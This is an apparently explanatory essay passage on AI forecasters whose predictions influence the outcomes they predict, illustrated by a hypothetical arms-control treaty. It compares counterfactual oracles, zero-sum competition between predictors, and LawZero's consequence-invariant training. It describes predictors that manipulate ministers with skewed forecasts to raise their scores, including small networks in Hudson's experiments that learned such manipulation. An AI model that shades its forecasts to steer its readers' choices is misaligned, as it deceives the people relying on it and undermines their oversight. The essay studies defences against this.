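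A conditional forecast can be accurate and still mislead a government about what to do. Governments tend to offer inspections when talks are already going well, so treaties might follow 85% of such offers even if making the offer now would raise the chance only to 76%. A question that begins "if the government offers inspections" could produce the 85% figure, but ministers need the 76%, which is P(treaty | do(offer)).

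An AI system can narrow the difference by also considering how the talks are going, who is in power and anything else that affects both the offer and the treaty. Ten yes-or-no circumstances give 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a panel of people but not for a machine. The institute is testing this in the strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect, which nobody can do with a treaty.

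### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke proposed another approach, the *counterfactual oracle*, in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017). The oracle earns a score only when nobody reads its answer. For each question, a random draw determines whether people will see the answer. If they won't, the developers keep it sealed until the outcome is known and then score it.

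A system that tries to maximise its score should therefore answer as though nobody will read the answer. It can't raise its score by influencing events, because only unread answers are scored and those have no influence. This removes the incentive to steer events even from a system that deliberately searches for the best-scoring answer, which training on old questions alone can't guarantee.

Training on sealed answers is very difficult for distant questions. Suppose developers put 1,000 ten-year questions to the system every year and seal 1% of the answers. They get ten scored answers a year, starting ten years from now. If training needed 10,000 scored answers, they would have to ask a million questions. Sealing half of the answers would be faster, but a government would have to make half of its decisions without the forecast it asked for. Developers could instead use questions that resolve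 within weeks, but they would again be relying on the system to generalise, in this case to ten-year questions.

A sealed forecast must also stay secret, and withholding one system's forecast from ministers may not be enough, because they may ask a similar system and get almost the same number.

The answers also describe a world without the forecast. For the treaty, the system would report a 50% chance, but the chance would rise to 56% once ministers had read the forecast. A counterfactual oracle is therefore most useful when the forecast has little influence, or when the reader wants to know what will happen if nobody intervenes, as with an asteroid forecast.

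### Making predictors compete

Hudson's own remedy is to ask two or more predictors and score each against the others. With two predictors and squared error, each one's score is the other's error minus its own, so the scores always add up to zero. If ministers choose an action that makes the outcome easier to predict, both errors fall, and neither predictor gains from encouraging that choice.

In the intensive care example, suppose two predictors both give a 95% chance of dying with extra care. The doctors withhold the care, and both predictors score zero. One of them could do better by giving the true figure of 20%. Under Hudson's rule, the doctors use the most favourable forecast for each option, so they would now give the care. The accurate forecast has an expected error of 0.16 and the false one 0.72, so the predictor that switched gains 0.56 points. If each predictor tries to maximise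 its score, they won't both keep giving the false forecast.

Hudson proves that under zero-sum scoring, when all the predictors know the true probabilities, every equilibrium leads the reader to the best option. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum ones can guarantee this. So another rule is unlikely to produce honest forecasting by luck.

Experiments with small neural networks support the theory. The networks forecast eight possible outcomes for each of eight actions, and Hudson deliberately rewarded them during training for influencing the reader's choice. Under ordinary scoring, they became more accurate about the action the reader took but less accurate across all the actions, and the reader's results soon stopped improving. Networks trained to compete kept improving on both measures. Competition also reduced manipulation that a network had already learned.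 When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, it did so faster than removing the reward for influence.

The proof leaves out much of what makes the treaty question hard. No predictor knows the true chance of a treaty in 2036. Two systems trained on the same data may make the same mistake, and then neither will lose points to the other. The incentive for honesty is also weaker for actions the reader doesn't take, which matters if ministers want to know what the options they rejected would have achieved. Like conditional forecasts, joint scoring requires that the forecast affect the outcome only through the reader's choice. Unless the predictors have learned to compete on questions that resolve sooner, neither gets any feedback until 2036.

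### Consequence-invariant training

LawZero proposes changing how the predictor is trained instead of how it is scored. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which one component makes predictions and separate, readable code decides what to release. For the treaty, it would work as follows.

1. **Sort the evidence.** Developers turn every source into a record of a fact or of someone's statement. If a minister has called the treaty inevitable, the record is that the minister said so, and whether it's true remains an open question.
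2. **Train on a fixed set of records.** The training target is the probability that the evidence and some initial assumptions support. Developers may not reward, rank or choose a version of the predictor because of what its forecasts cause, or because of what they expect those forecasts to cause.
3. **Treat a released forecast as an action.** The predictor learns to answer questions such as "How likely is the treaty if we publish 80%?" This is P(Y | do(F = 0.8)), and the correct answer is 68%. That answer never returns to the training as a reward.
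4. **Find the self-consistent forecasts.** The code asks this question for different numbers and looks for one that matches its own result. Here it finds 60%. If no number matches exactly, it can pick one that comes close.
5. **Choose and check.** If several forecasts are self-consistent, the code chooses between them by a written rule that auditors can inspect, such as a preference for the one with the lower predicted risk of harm. It releases nothing if the predictor estimates that releasing the forecast would add too much to that risk.

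Developers can add the eventual outcome to the records used to train a later system, but they can't use it to adjust the current one. The later system would learn from events that earlier forecasts influenced, so developers would also need to record those forecasts.

Bengio and colleagues define the central requirement as a kind of symmetry. For example, if a counter moves one step left or right each turn and the forecast influences its direction, swapping left and right throughout the future leaves everything equally probable under the initial assumptions. Training is *consequence-invariant* if swaps like this make no difference to it. A predictor with the same symmetry can't pull the counter from both sides towards a point ten steps to the right, because it would have to pull equally hard towards the matching point on the left. But it could pull the counter back to its starting point, because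 the swap doesn't move that point. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap.

They also prove a limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training starts, when the possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the most that training could multiply such a share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000 (invented values), the chance would be at most one in a million. Nobody can calculate either number in practice, so the case for safety depends on arguments that both are small.

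R is supposed to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In one example, a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies would have to misjudge 10,000 of them, all in the dangerous direction, to seriously harm 100 users. Very few possible predictors would do that by accident. But steering the treaty takes only one error, a forecast of 80% instead of 60%. Bengio and colleagues restrict their result to harms that need coordination, so it offers little protection against a single influential forecast. The ban on rewarding consequences still helps, because training would then not reward a forecast of 80% for its effect on the treaty.

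The third step may be the hardest. It requires estimating how ministers will react to the forecast, and past records contain few reactions to forecasts from a similar system. The paper suggests adding small artificial situations in which a prediction affects its own outcome. These could teach the system that forecasts have effects, but not that the effect on this treaty is 0.4. If the effect were actually 0.2 and the starting chance were still 36%, the self-consistent forecast would be 45% instead of 60%.

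Written rules make the remaining choice visible but don't make it neutral. Suppose the treaty needed many countries, each of which would sign only if it expected the others to, and forecasts of 20% and 80% were both self-consistent. Whoever wrote the rule for choosing between them would have a large say in whether the treaty came into force. That is better than leaving the choice to unknown tendencies inside the predictor, but a government might reasonably want to make it itself.

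### What to do about the treaty

The approaches would give the government different numbers, and the numbers would have different effects:

| Approach | What ministers read | Chance of a treaty afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the expected score | 80% | 68% |
| Score only unread forecasts | 50% | 56% |
| Publish a self-consistent forecast | 60% | 60% |
| Publish a conditional forecast | 76% with the offer, 36% without | 76% if they want the treaty and make the offer |

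The conditional forecast is the most useful one for ministers deciding on inspections. The 60% forecast is accurate, but it gives them little help because it includes a guess about what they will do. An outsider who can't affect the treaty, such as a company planning a factory near the border, might prefer the single 60% figure.

The government should therefore ask what would happen if it made a specific offer by a specific date, such as annual inspections of twenty named bases from 2028. It should specify whether a signature is enough or the treaty must also be ratified. It should also say that it wants a forecast of the offer's effect, not of how often treaties follow offers. Adding earlier milestones, such as whether formal talks will open by the end of 2028, would give the forecaster some feedback after two years instead of ten. Forecasts can also influence whether these milestones are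 met, so the milestone questions need their own conditions.

The safest available choice is to train the system on records from before its first published forecast, and to choose between versions on past data alone. Asking two systems under joint scoring is also sensible, especially if their developers used different data. Developers could ask the system several hundred ten-year questions on unrelated subjects now and seal the answers. The answers wouldn't help with this treaty, but by 2036 they would provide evidence about long-range skill that nobody has today.

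If ministers publish either conditional number, they should publish both, along with the date and the assumptions about who will read them. They may have a good reason to publish neither, because a rival that learns that inspections would raise the chance of a treaty from 36% to 76% also learns how much its own agreement is worth, and might demand more. Keeping the forecast secret would stop it from influencing the rival in this way, but ministers would still act on what they had read.

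In 2036 the government will know whether it has a treaty, but it will learn little from this about how good the forecast was. If ministers make the offer, nobody will ever be able to check the 36% forecast for making no offer. And if another system had put the chance with the offer at 38%, a signed treaty would favour the 76% forecast over that one by only two to one.
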